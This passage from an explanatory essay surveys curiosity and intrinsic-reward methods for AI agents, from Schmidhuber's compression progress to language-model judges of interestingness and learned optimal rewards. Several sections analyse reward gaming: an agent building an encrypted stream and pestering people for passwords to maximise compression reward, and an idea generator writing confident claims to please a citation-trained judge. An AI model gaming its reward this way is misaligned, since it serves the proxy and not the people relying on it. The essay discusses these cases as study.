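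Much of the support Schmidhuber gives for his theory is anecdotal. For example, he describes seeing an idiotic grin on his own face in the mirror whenever his juggling improved. A reporter who covered his 2009 talk on the theory for The New Atlantis objected that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not the simple equations that might lie behind it. According to the theory, the pleasure comes from discovering the regularity, perhaps unconsciously. But if the discovery can be unconscious, almost any pleasure in a painting will fit the theory. Schmidhuber saw the need for a sharper test and suggested asking people whether their enjoyment is strongest when their predictions improve fastest.

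### The encrypted stream

The talk took place at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, recalls in *Unforeseen maximum* that the speaker proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, one that would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky raised a more serious objection from the audience, suggesting that the AI would instead build a device that picks a secret key, encrypts a perfectly regular stream of 1s and 0s, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key.

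Suppose the stream consists of n zeros and the key has k bits. Before the key arrives, the encrypted stream looks random, so the shortest program the robot can find for its record must contain all n bits. Afterwards, the program needs only the key, a decryption routine and an instruction to write n zeros, which take k bits plus a small constant. The robot therefore gains about n − k bits. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits and a modern key has 256, so the robot gains nearly 8 billion bits for reading one short number, compared with several hundred for discovering the pattern of the blinking status light.

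Few data sources could give the robot more reward than the encrypted stream. The robot can save each recorded bit only once, so its total reward over a lifetime can't exceed the number of bits it records, and the encrypted stream yields almost that much. A camera pointed at the real world yields less because it also records a good deal of noise that no discovery will ever remove. The device has to choose the key itself, because if the robot chose it, the robot could compress the stream from the start and would earn nothing. No special equipment is needed, since a laboratory that keeps encrypted backups of repetitive log files already has such streams, and the robot would only have to keep asking people for the passwords.

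Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Steve Rayhawk with a very similar objection, in which the agent records the output of a pseudorandom generator and then looks up the seed that produced it. Looks finds that the objection fails under Schmidhuber's basic measure, which ignores running time, because a short program can try every possible key until one reproduces the opening of the stream, and then decrypt the rest. The program only has to store the opening, and about k bits of it are enough to identify a k-bit key, so learning the key saves nothing. The objection succeeds when running time matters, because a program that may have to try 2²⁵⁶ keys will never finish on any physical computer. Looks points out that the theory is meant for agents that can't run such a search.

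Another measure in Schmidhuber's paper adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The search program then measures about 2k bits, k for the stored opening and k for the time, and the key reduces this to about k. (Looks arrives at an even smaller gain, but he seems not to count the stored opening.) This would cut the reward for a gigabyte of encrypted zeros from 8 billion bits to a few hundred, but only by counting a search program that the robot could never run. A robot that can use only the programs it has actually run will store the stream bit by bit, so its reward when the key arrives is still n − k.

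Another defence is that compression progress doesn't have to be the only goal. Schmidhuber's formal version adds the curiosity reward to an external reward from a teacher or the environment, and he writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that others give them. This answers the charge that he offered a complete set of values, at least for the written theory. It doesn't show that better compression always helps with other problems, since the key to one encrypted stream of zeros doesn't help with anything else, even the next stream.

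Looks himself proposes to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. Progress on books or human faces would count, unlike progress on pseudorandom sequences. I think this works, but only by giving up the claim that compression alone can pick out what matters. All the information about usefulness is in the weights, and the theory doesn't explain where they come from.

The objection is also limited to what a powerful agent would do if it pursued compression progress as far as it could. A weak agent without such devices might spend its time on something much closer to science. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate a general mistake, in which a designer considers the options he can think of, finds that the one with the highest reward is good, and forgets that the agent will search a larger set. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2016, he stresses that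 an option from that larger set can look ridiculous to people and still have the highest reward.

### Can an agent tell where progress will come?

Even if a designer is happy with compression progress as a goal, the agent only finds out how much it can compress something after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress on a subject predicts further progress. When people call something interesting, they ordinarily mean something close to this, that there is probably more to find out about it.

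They treat whatever the agent is studying as a string of bits, and they follow the length of its shortest known description as the search goes on. Each sudden drop in that length is a breakthrough. Suppose the last breakthrough came from a model of m bits, and the agent has since considered every model of up to t bits without another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length, and they prove that the chance of a further breakthrough is roughly

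2^−(t − m),

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Every extra bit of stagnation therefore halves the chance. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. This is awkward for practical methods that rank tasks by how large the latest improvement was.

The result depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet. The formula holds if the strings are typed at random, and also if they are the output of programs typed at random. The second case is much more promising, because short programs often produce data with hidden structure. If the current best description is 100 bits longer than the point the search has reached, the expected further progress is about 2,500 times as large as in the first case. But if programs that take a long time to run are also very unlikely, the expected progress is practically zero, because the search would already have found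 any breakthrough worth having.

The proofs use running times that no real computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also exhaustively ran small programs in three simple computing systems (about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs), for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress, and less was expected the longer progress had stalled. The penalty for long running times mattered less than the theory suggested. Nobody knows which of these worlds, if any, a laboratory most resembles. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather and living things have structure at every scale, in which case a long history of discoveries would suggest more to come even after a pause, but they haven't found a formal description of such a world.

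So an agent may well be able to guess what it can still learn, but that guess needn't indicate what people would find useful. A device that reveals a new key every hour, for example, would always have produced a recent breakthrough, whether or not anyone had a use for the keys. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss the worry that their measure ignores content. They reply that taking content into account amounts to choosing a better assumption about which strings are likely. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict compression, but knowing that mathematical proofs tend to reward further study doesn't show which proofs anybody needs. They are also sceptical of letting a model of human judgement choose what to learn, as a system called OMNI does, because a machine may learn nothing from material that would teach a person something.

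### Bringing in an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer, as Sigaud and colleagues do, but they also state what the observer has to find. A system produces a series of artifacts, which may be designs, proofs or an agent's successive strategies, and the observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss, or error, in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both

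- novel: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected ℓ(t, T′) is greater than the expected ℓ(t, T);
- learnable: for any T, the expected loss falls as t gets closer to T.

A series of artifacts is open-ended for an observer if the artifacts eventually become harder to predict when the observer stops learning, but studying more of the past always helps the observer predict them. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a series of aircraft designs. A mouse can't learn anything from them, and an alien that knows everything about flight isn't surprised by them, but they are open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering.

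The definition excludes some trivia. Each unread entry in a table of random bits has an expected loss of exactly 1 bit, however many others the observer has read, so the table is neither novel nor learnable. A device that encrypts each new stream with a new key also fails, because the old keys don't help with the next one. A system passes if each artifact builds on earlier ones and goes beyond them. But a machine that invented ever more elaborate rules for a card game would also pass, even if nobody played the game.

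The definition can account for usefulness only through the observer's loss. Hughes and colleagues say that the interesting parts of an artifact are "those features which the observer decides are useful to learn about". An observer whose loss covers only the yeast would not treat a better account of the compressor as novel or learnable. This solves the problem of the two laboratories in principle, since their losses would differ even if their data were the same. But in practice, someone has to write the loss down, and the definition requires the observer to fix it in advance, without any knowledge of the system. That is difficult for people who expect a robot to show them things they didn't know they should care about.

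Hughes and colleagues think human observers should come first, because the aim is to produce things of value to people and society. Choosing a human observer greatly narrows the search, but it also makes what can be learned depend on human memory. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. The series then stops being learnable for that reader, though a machine with a larger memory could go on. To stay open-ended for its laboratory, the robot therefore has to teach at a pace that people can follow.

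A system can be open-ended to a human observer without learning much that people find useful. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended because its strategies surprised experts and people who studied them played better against it, but everything it discovered was about a board game. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, covered a much wider range, but its abilities stopped surprising people after about a month of training.

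### What people are curious about

If the observer is to be human, it would help to know what people choose to learn when nobody tells them to. Calling something "interesting" can hide whether it is useful, and to whom. A video of toppling dominoes may be interesting to watch but have no further use. Knowing where its charging socket is helps the robot itself. Knowing about the biologist's penicillin allergy helps somebody else, and the laboratory is paying for this last kind of learning.

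The evidence that people follow their own learning progress is fairly good. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among several learning activities, including some that nobody could learn. They tested whether people chose by how well they were doing, how fast they were improving, or both. Their results support the idea that these signals, which are easy to compute, keep people from wasting effort on unlearnable activities while still drawing them to difficult ones. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues gave people several environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved on, they chose the next environment by how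 much progress they expected to make and how new it looked.

There is less agreement on what people track. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that learning progress has no standard formula and that several different mechanisms would fit the name. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for using the absolute size of the change, so that suddenly getting worse at something would attract a learner as much as getting better. Whichever measure is used, learning progress can guide people to what they can learn without showing whether it is worth the effort. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people's curiosity did not depend on how much effort they expected to spend.

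Curiosity about physical events looks different. Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, recruited 1,800 people online to rate simulated videos of physical events, such as objects rolling, dropping and colliding, from 1 for dull to 5 for most interesting. They then computed various intrinsic rewards for the same videos, using a neural network trained to predict the physics. People agreed with one another closely enough that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.94 with the average ratings. The best single reward, prediction error, reached 0.36. The correlation for learning progress was positive or negative depending on how long the network had trained, though this was the network's progress, not the viewers'. Of the measures added to prediction error, the number of collisions improved the prediction of ratings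 most. People apparently like to watch things crash, but that is a poor reason for a robot to study crashes.

Two studies of video games compare intrinsic rewards with what people do rather than what they say. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven agents in three Atari games and five of them in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs and more than 2 billion steps. They shrank every image to a grid of 8 by 8 cells and measured how much the set of images an agent had seen overlapped with the set human players had seen. They correlated this overlap with the game's own reward and with three intrinsic measures. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain is how much an agent learns about which actions lead where. Empowerment is how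 much an agent's actions determine what it sees next.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| The game's reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

By these numbers, an agent that sees a wide variety of things resembles a human player more than a high-scoring agent does. Part of this match may be mechanical, because an agent that never leaves one corner of the game has low entropy and also misses most of what people saw, and the sample included agents that acted at random or did nothing. Overlap with where people went also doesn't show what they wanted there.

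Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, came closer to measuring usefulness. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes, with no visible score and no instructions about what to aim for. The researchers then counted achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools, many of which require earlier ones. Players with higher entropy and higher empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain had no such link. The suggested explanation, which fits the argument from trivia, is that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action on every object, even though most of those actions do nothing.

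This seems to contradict Matusch and colleagues, who found that information gain did nearly as well as entropy. But they summed the information over an agent's whole life, so an agent that explored more would get a higher total. Lidayan and colleagues averaged it per step, which comes closer to measuring how a player spends each moment.

Empowerment concerns what a player can do as well as what the player knows. In a given situation, it is the largest amount of information that a choice of action can carry about what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits, and if every action leads to the same result, it is zero. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept climbing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding variety early on and control later. However, the link with achievements is partly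 built in, because the game awards achievements for changes that the player controls, and the measure leaves out ordinary movement. Control is also useful primarily to whoever has it, so a robot with keys to every cupboard in a laboratory has more control whether or not anyone who works there is better off.

The children also talked to themselves as they played. Among the ten who said enough to analyse, those who spent more of their speech on goals, such as needing wood or meat, unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions showed no such link. This suggests that having an aim goes with success, though ten children are far too few to settle anything.

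The results from the study's artificial agents suggest the same thing. Agents trained on intrinsic rewards explored less well than the adults. An agent with a hand-written reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements beat the intrinsically rewarded agents on most scores. It also matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game, but only after more than a hundred times as much play. Unlike the intrinsic rewards, its reward included a list of things worth learning to do. The game's designer could supply that list because he had made the game.

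## Can a language model judge what is worth learning?

Nobody can write such a list for a laboratory in advance, but people have written a great deal about laboratories. Protocols, textbooks, papers and forum complaints contain far more about contaminated cell cultures than about the order of coats on hooks, because the people who wrote them cared more about the cultures. A language model trained on this text may have learned some of these priorities. If so, the designer could describe to the model what the robot might learn next, ask which options are worth learning, and use the answers to filter or score them. Researchers call a model used this way a model of interestingness, because it predicts which tasks or findings people would judge worth pursuing.

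This partly answers the argument from trivia, since the text adds information about people that the earlier formulas left out. But that information is about people in general, so someone would still have to tell the model whether this laboratory studies yeast or tests freezers.

### Rewarding what a model suggests

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tried the idea in Crafter, the simplified relative of Minecraft. In their method, ELLM, a program describes the agent's situation in words. A language model receives the description, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?", and replies with several goals. The agent acts, and a second program describes what it just did. Another language model turns that description and each goal into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the meanings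 are similar. The reward is

r = maxᵢ cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise,

where c is the description of what the agent did, the gᵢ are the suggested goals and E gives the vector. An agent that has just chopped down a tree therefore earns nearly 1 if chopping a tree was among the suggestions. It can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

Du and colleagues also gave the agent many useless actions, such as trying to eat a zombie, so that it would have plenty of trivial things to explore. Agents that pursued only novelty unlocked fewer than 3 of the game's achievements per episode. ELLM's agent unlocked about 6, and an agent rewarded using a correct list of sensible goals unlocked about 9.

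About 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible and possible at that moment, while 16% went against common sense. Of the goals that earned the agent a reward, 32% went against common sense. Perhaps some of the silly goals were easy to carry out, in which case a learner would tend to earn rewards for goals the model had misjudged.

A language model's omissions may be worse than its silly suggestions. The model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which a Crafter player needs in order to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill, because nothing else in the reward encourages it. They suggest adding a reward for novelty, or telling the model what the agent has achieved so far.

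### How OMNI chooses the next task

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, combine a language model's judgement with learning progress, which here means a recent change in the agent's success rate at a task. Their program regularly tests the agent on every task and corrects the result for luck. If the agent succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts and random actions succeed in a fraction q, the corrected rate is (s − q)/(1 − q). The program keeps a fast and a slow running average of this rate and passes both through the function

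f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two results. The function gives more weight to tasks the agent is only beginning to master, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. Because the difference is absolute, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

Next, the program uses the language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. It puts the task with the highest success rate into the interesting set, then asks the model which of the others would be boring to someone who can already do that one. It then adds the most successful task that remains and asks again, until every task is sorted. If the agent is best at collecting wood, for example, "collect 2 wood" should be removed as boring at once, and "place table" might be the next task added.

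Finally, the program turns learning progress into a sampling weight for each task, multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001 and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. A task that the model wrongly labels as boring becomes very rare, but the agent can still come across it, unlike the wooden pickaxe in ELLM.

The main experiment used 15 of Crafter's own 22 tasks, leaving out the survival tasks. Zhang and colleagues added 90 boring tasks, repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone, in ten runs of 100 million steps each. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

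| | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks than the agent that spent its time practising them, presumably because making an iron pickaxe requires collecting plenty of wood first.

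### Who decided what was boring?

Zhang and colleagues chose the 15 interesting tasks and wrote the 90 repeats. Their prompt gave the language model, GPT-3, three worked examples in which repeats of a task the player had mastered were labelled "False", meaning not interesting. When they replaced GPT-3 with a hand-written sorter that followed their definition perfectly, the results were about the same. So GPT-3 could apply the researchers' definition, but so could a program that deleted every task with a number in it.

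Two variations were harder. In one, the boring tasks included compounds, such as collecting wood and then making a stone pickaxe. OMNI's agent learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, as many as with the hand-written sorter and two more than with learning progress alone. The other variation added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as they would be to an English speaker, but the agent knew no English and had to learn each phrase from scratch. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks in all, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone. The hand-written sorter, which counted the synonyms as interesting, led to 389. Adding to the prompt that the agent didn't understand synonyms raised OMNI's total to 393.

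Herrmann and Schmidhuber worried about the reverse case, in which a machine learns nothing from material that would teach a person something. Here, the judge predicted what would be new to a person better than what would be new to this learner. Adding a sentence to the prompt fixed the problem, but the researchers noticed it only because they had a perfect sorter to compare the judge against.

Zhang and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-4, invent tasks in a simulated kitchen without giving it worked examples. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 using learning progress and none using random choice. However, those two methods had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult. GPT-4 did propose feasible tasks, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of that from the benefit of judging which tasks are interesting.

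### Tasks written in code

In the kitchen, the agent could only do what the simulator's makers had provided for. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the surroundings and the reward as well. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have solved or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones and asks a model for a new task that is learnable and interesting. A model then writes the task as a Python program, including the objects, the reward at each step and when an attempt ends. If the program doesn't run, the system sends the error messages to the model, which can try up to five times to fix it. A second interest check compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.

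An agent trains on each task that survives, starting from the skills of an agent that solved a similar one. If it fails, the model can make the task easier or rewrite the reward. Solved tasks serve as stepping stones, things that have no use now but later make useful learning possible. In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. These tasks led to one that combined both features, which an agent also learned. Agents in that run solved 16 tasks and failed at 6.

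Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that had no judgements of interest. The full system produced a wider variety of tasks and scored higher on a count of new tasks that agents solved. But the count included only tasks that a language model judged interesting, which favours a system that has already used a language model to filter its tasks. The measure of variety avoids this circularity, though varied ball-kicking and platform-crossing tasks may all be trivial.

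The system also relies on a model to write the test that decides whether an agent has succeeded. In a study with 50 people, human judgments matched the test results in 72.7% of cases. The agent never trains on this test, so it isn't rewarded for fooling it. But when the test wrongly passes an attempt, the task still enters the archive as a success, and later tasks may build on it. A laboratory would struggle to rely on a robot that was wrong this often about which techniques it had learned.

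### Do the models agree with people?

Unlike these experiments, *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) asked people what interested them. In the study, 63 people with some college mathematics rated problems from American school competitions, and hand-written variants of them, from 0 to 100 for interest. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems. Between a model's average ratings and people's, R² (the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other can account for) ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. Two random halves of the human group reached only 0.72 with each other, so the best models matched people's average ratings about as well as could be hoped. But there were only 18 problems, and the inclusion of "What is 28 + 13?" probably made agreement easier.

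The models did much worse at reflecting how people differ. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one group's ratings of a problem would have to shift to match the other's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the people, 12.4 between people and the closest model, the small Mistral 7B, and about 21 or 22 for GPT-5 and o3, two of OpenAI's stronger models at the time. So a more capable model is not necessarily a better guide to taste. Pooling the answers of four models brought the distance down to 9.1.

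The reasoning models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The R² between the two was 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A robot that relied on such a model to decide what to learn might keep choosing the hardest thing it could find.

An agent that invents its own tasks will mostly need to judge things no person wrote, so the most relevant result for it comes from problems written by language models. On these problems, the best model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.34, an R² of about 0.11, and even that could have been due to chance. Models that agreed well with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at judging these. Fewer people rated each problem, which made the average ratings noisier, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop in agreement.

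In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) looked at what mathematicians do instead of asking them what they find interesting. Mathlib is a large library of theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, link some from curated lists such as a list of 100 famous theorems, and call some by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff tested how well various scores could pick out these theorems. The figures below give the chance that a score ranks a chosen theorem above one that wasn't chosen, so guessing would get 0.5.

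| Score | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Features known once it is proved | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Features and language model together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The features are simple measurements, such as statement length, proof size and the range of subfields the proof draws on. When the language model could also see the proof, it tied with the features on main results and named theorems and did better on the lists. Gangloff attributes the model's lead to knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks.

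That knowledge won't help with a theorem nobody has seen before. A judge that relies on the canon will tend to favour the familiar, and there are other signs of this tendency. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. The simple features are a partial remedy, since they apply to a new theorem as easily as to an old one. But somebody thought each theorem in Mathlib was worth writing down, so the study doesn't show how well either score would work on the endless supply of true statements a machine could generate.

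Gangloff also found that tastes are largely shared. A single set of weights on the features kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three ways of singling out a theorem. Algebraists and probabilists did not seem to weigh the features differently, although individual authors had small, stable preferences. This is encouraging for building one model to serve many people.

The first row of the table is less encouraging, because how much later proofs use a theorem only weakly predicts whether mathematicians single it out. Adding this information to the other features barely improved the predictions. Use within a library of proofs is a narrow kind of usefulness, and it probably favours routine lemmas. Still, even a perfect model of what mathematicians find interesting would poorly predict what other mathematicians end up needing.

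### Does a promising idea turn out well?

A model that agreed with people perfectly would also repeat their mistakes about what will be worth the effort. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how large those mistakes can be in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They used research proposals about how to prompt language models, some written by human experts and some by an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already scored the proposals from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned 43 of the proposals to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and then wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a human or the AI.

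Before the projects were carried out, the AI's ideas scored higher, averaging 5.65 for excitement against 4.40 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI's ideas averaged 3.90 and the human ideas 4.48. The human ideas now scored higher on every measure, but with so few projects the difference could be chance. The AI's scores fell much more than the human scores, and that difference was statistically significant.

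Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may propose better ideas, but the result about the reviewers is likely to hold for longer. Their scores for a proposal were almost useless for predicting the scores of the finished project. For the human ideas, the correlations on the four measures were between −0.08 and 0.21. For the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to become less exciting projects. These figures are rough because they come from only 19 human and 24 AI projects.

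The reviewers' comments help explain why. When they read a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. When they read a finished paper, they looked at whether the method had worked, whether the comparison was fair and how much computing it took. One AI proposal won praise for its plan to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer criticised that choice. Such changes affected only six ideas, and the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those ideas out.

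These experts were judging ideas in their own field, for projects designed to take three months. If the laboratory robot's model of interestingness imitates their judgement, it will give high scores to plans that sound good. Si and colleagues suggest training models on how past projects turned out, so that the predicted result could serve as the reward.

### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict which of two papers other researchers cited more. The team collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations. The model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them, and earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper. This training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting an answer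 only if it stayed the same when the two papers swapped places. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger model without this training, scored 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the training data ended, the trained model scored 83.1%.

Abstracts evidently contain much information about which papers will attract attention, but attention partly reflects fashion. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can expect over an unlimited future, but they have to train the judge on the citations papers have collected so far. Choosing a paper that everyone ignores for twenty years and then needs would therefore count against the judge. Pairing papers by field and date keeps the judge from choosing a paper just because its field is crowded, though it can still favor a crowded topic within a field. In a published example, its reasoning includes "Citation Momentum" as well as how long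 the topic is likely to matter.

They then used the judge as a reward. A second model reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair of ideas. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats five of seven rivals earns 5/7. After this training, an ensemble of evaluators usually preferred the model's ideas to those of the untrained version.

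An agent trained this way may only be learning to get high scores from the judge. Zhang and colleagues warned about this with OMNI, saying that if a task generator were trained on the model's verdicts, the verdicts might stop indicating what is interesting. The judge here learned from abstracts of papers reporting finished work, but the second model writes abstracts for work that nobody has done. If confident claims of success correlate with citations in real papers, the second model can earn more reward by writing confident claims. Zhang and colleagues propose collecting fresh human ratings as often as necessary to correct the judge. That should help with ideas that people can recognise as bad, but the experts in the execution study couldn't reliably recognise bad ideas from the proposals.

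### What a capable agent does without a reward

Many of today's agents run on language models, so any sense of what is interesting that the model has absorbed can guide the agent directly. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there with no task, score or reward. The island and the agent's session reset every hour, and only the agent's notes and programs carried over. In these runs, a file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored, so the agents still had some hint about what to do.

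The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled with the rock, threw cubes through the ring and ran experiments on the island's physics. None of them stopped or repeated one thing endlessly. They differed a lot from one another. One laid out a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

Some of this activity proved useful. Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents an hour for each of four goals and compared them with agents that had never seen the island. When the goal was to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. When the goal was to build many towers, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 newcomers. The two groups did about equally well when the goal was to build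 the tallest single tower. The researchers had picked goals that involved building and throwing, which most agents had already been doing on their own, so the results don't show that an agent left to itself would learn what somebody else needs.

The model's weights never changed, so everything the agents learned was in their notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of how to make new cubes by throwing the rock, one agent's average fell from six towers to two. The notes also preserved mistakes. Another agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. The agent got no reward for predicting correctly, so it had no incentive to recheck the belief.

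Six of the agents discovered that a block thrown mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher, which the island's designers didn't know. Deleting this trick from one agent's notes raised the time it needed to land a block on the highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. No text about the island could have contained the trick, so a model trained on human writing can lead an agent to facts that nobody has written down. But the question behind the trick was familiar, since physics textbooks explain that a moving thrower adds speed to the ball. A discovery that depended on a question nobody had thought to ask would be a harder test.

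## Can the reward be learned instead of written by hand?

A hand-written reward is its designer's guess about what will make an agent learn well, and a language model's rating of what is interesting is also a guess. A designer could instead try many rewards, see what agents learn under each one, and keep the reward that produces the best agents. The designer would still need a way to score the agents, such as counting the successful experiments a laboratory robot contributes to over its working life. But judging a robot after ten years is easier than predicting on its first day which lessons should earn a reward.

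### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a particular learner, with its learning algorithm and all its limitations, and a range of environments it might live in. Give it a reward function r, let it learn for a lifetime, and write h for the complete record of that lifetime. A fitness function F gives the record a single score. The optimal reward is

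r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where E is the average over the environments and over the lifetimes that the learner might lead in them with reward r.

The obvious candidate for r is fitness. If fitness is the number of worms eaten, the agent gets 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. Since this reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward does at least as well as it, and can do far better when the learner is limited.

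In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a grid of nine squares. There is always one worm, at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it. Its world model also wrongly assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has already checked. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

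r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term pays it for doing things it hasn't done lately.

With a reward for eating alone, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It tended to get stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward weighted the second term much more heavily than eating (0.989 versus 0.147), and with it the bird ate 408.7.

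In another experiment, an agent had to learn something before it became useful. The agent lived for 20,000 steps in a set of rooms with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one penalised hunger less while the agent was opening a box. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learning the way between them, so it was ready when the food arrived. The search could find this reward because it had scored many complete lifetimes, and in all of them the food eventually came in boxes. A designer with one robot and no earlier lifetimes to look at wouldn't know which skills to make it practise.

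Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating and opening boxes are both rewarded because they tend to raise fitness, though eating does so more directly. Even sex is only a predictor of reproductive success in animals. On this view, Baldassarre's contrast between what is useful now and what may be useful later describes two ends of a single scale.

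The argument for a separate inner reward depends on the learner's limitations. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximising only its expected number of descendants. Rewards for intermediate steps help agents that lack this understanding. The best reward for the bird would therefore change if the bird could remember which corridors it had checked. A reward that suits a weak learner may also hold back a stronger one.

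### Three ways to search

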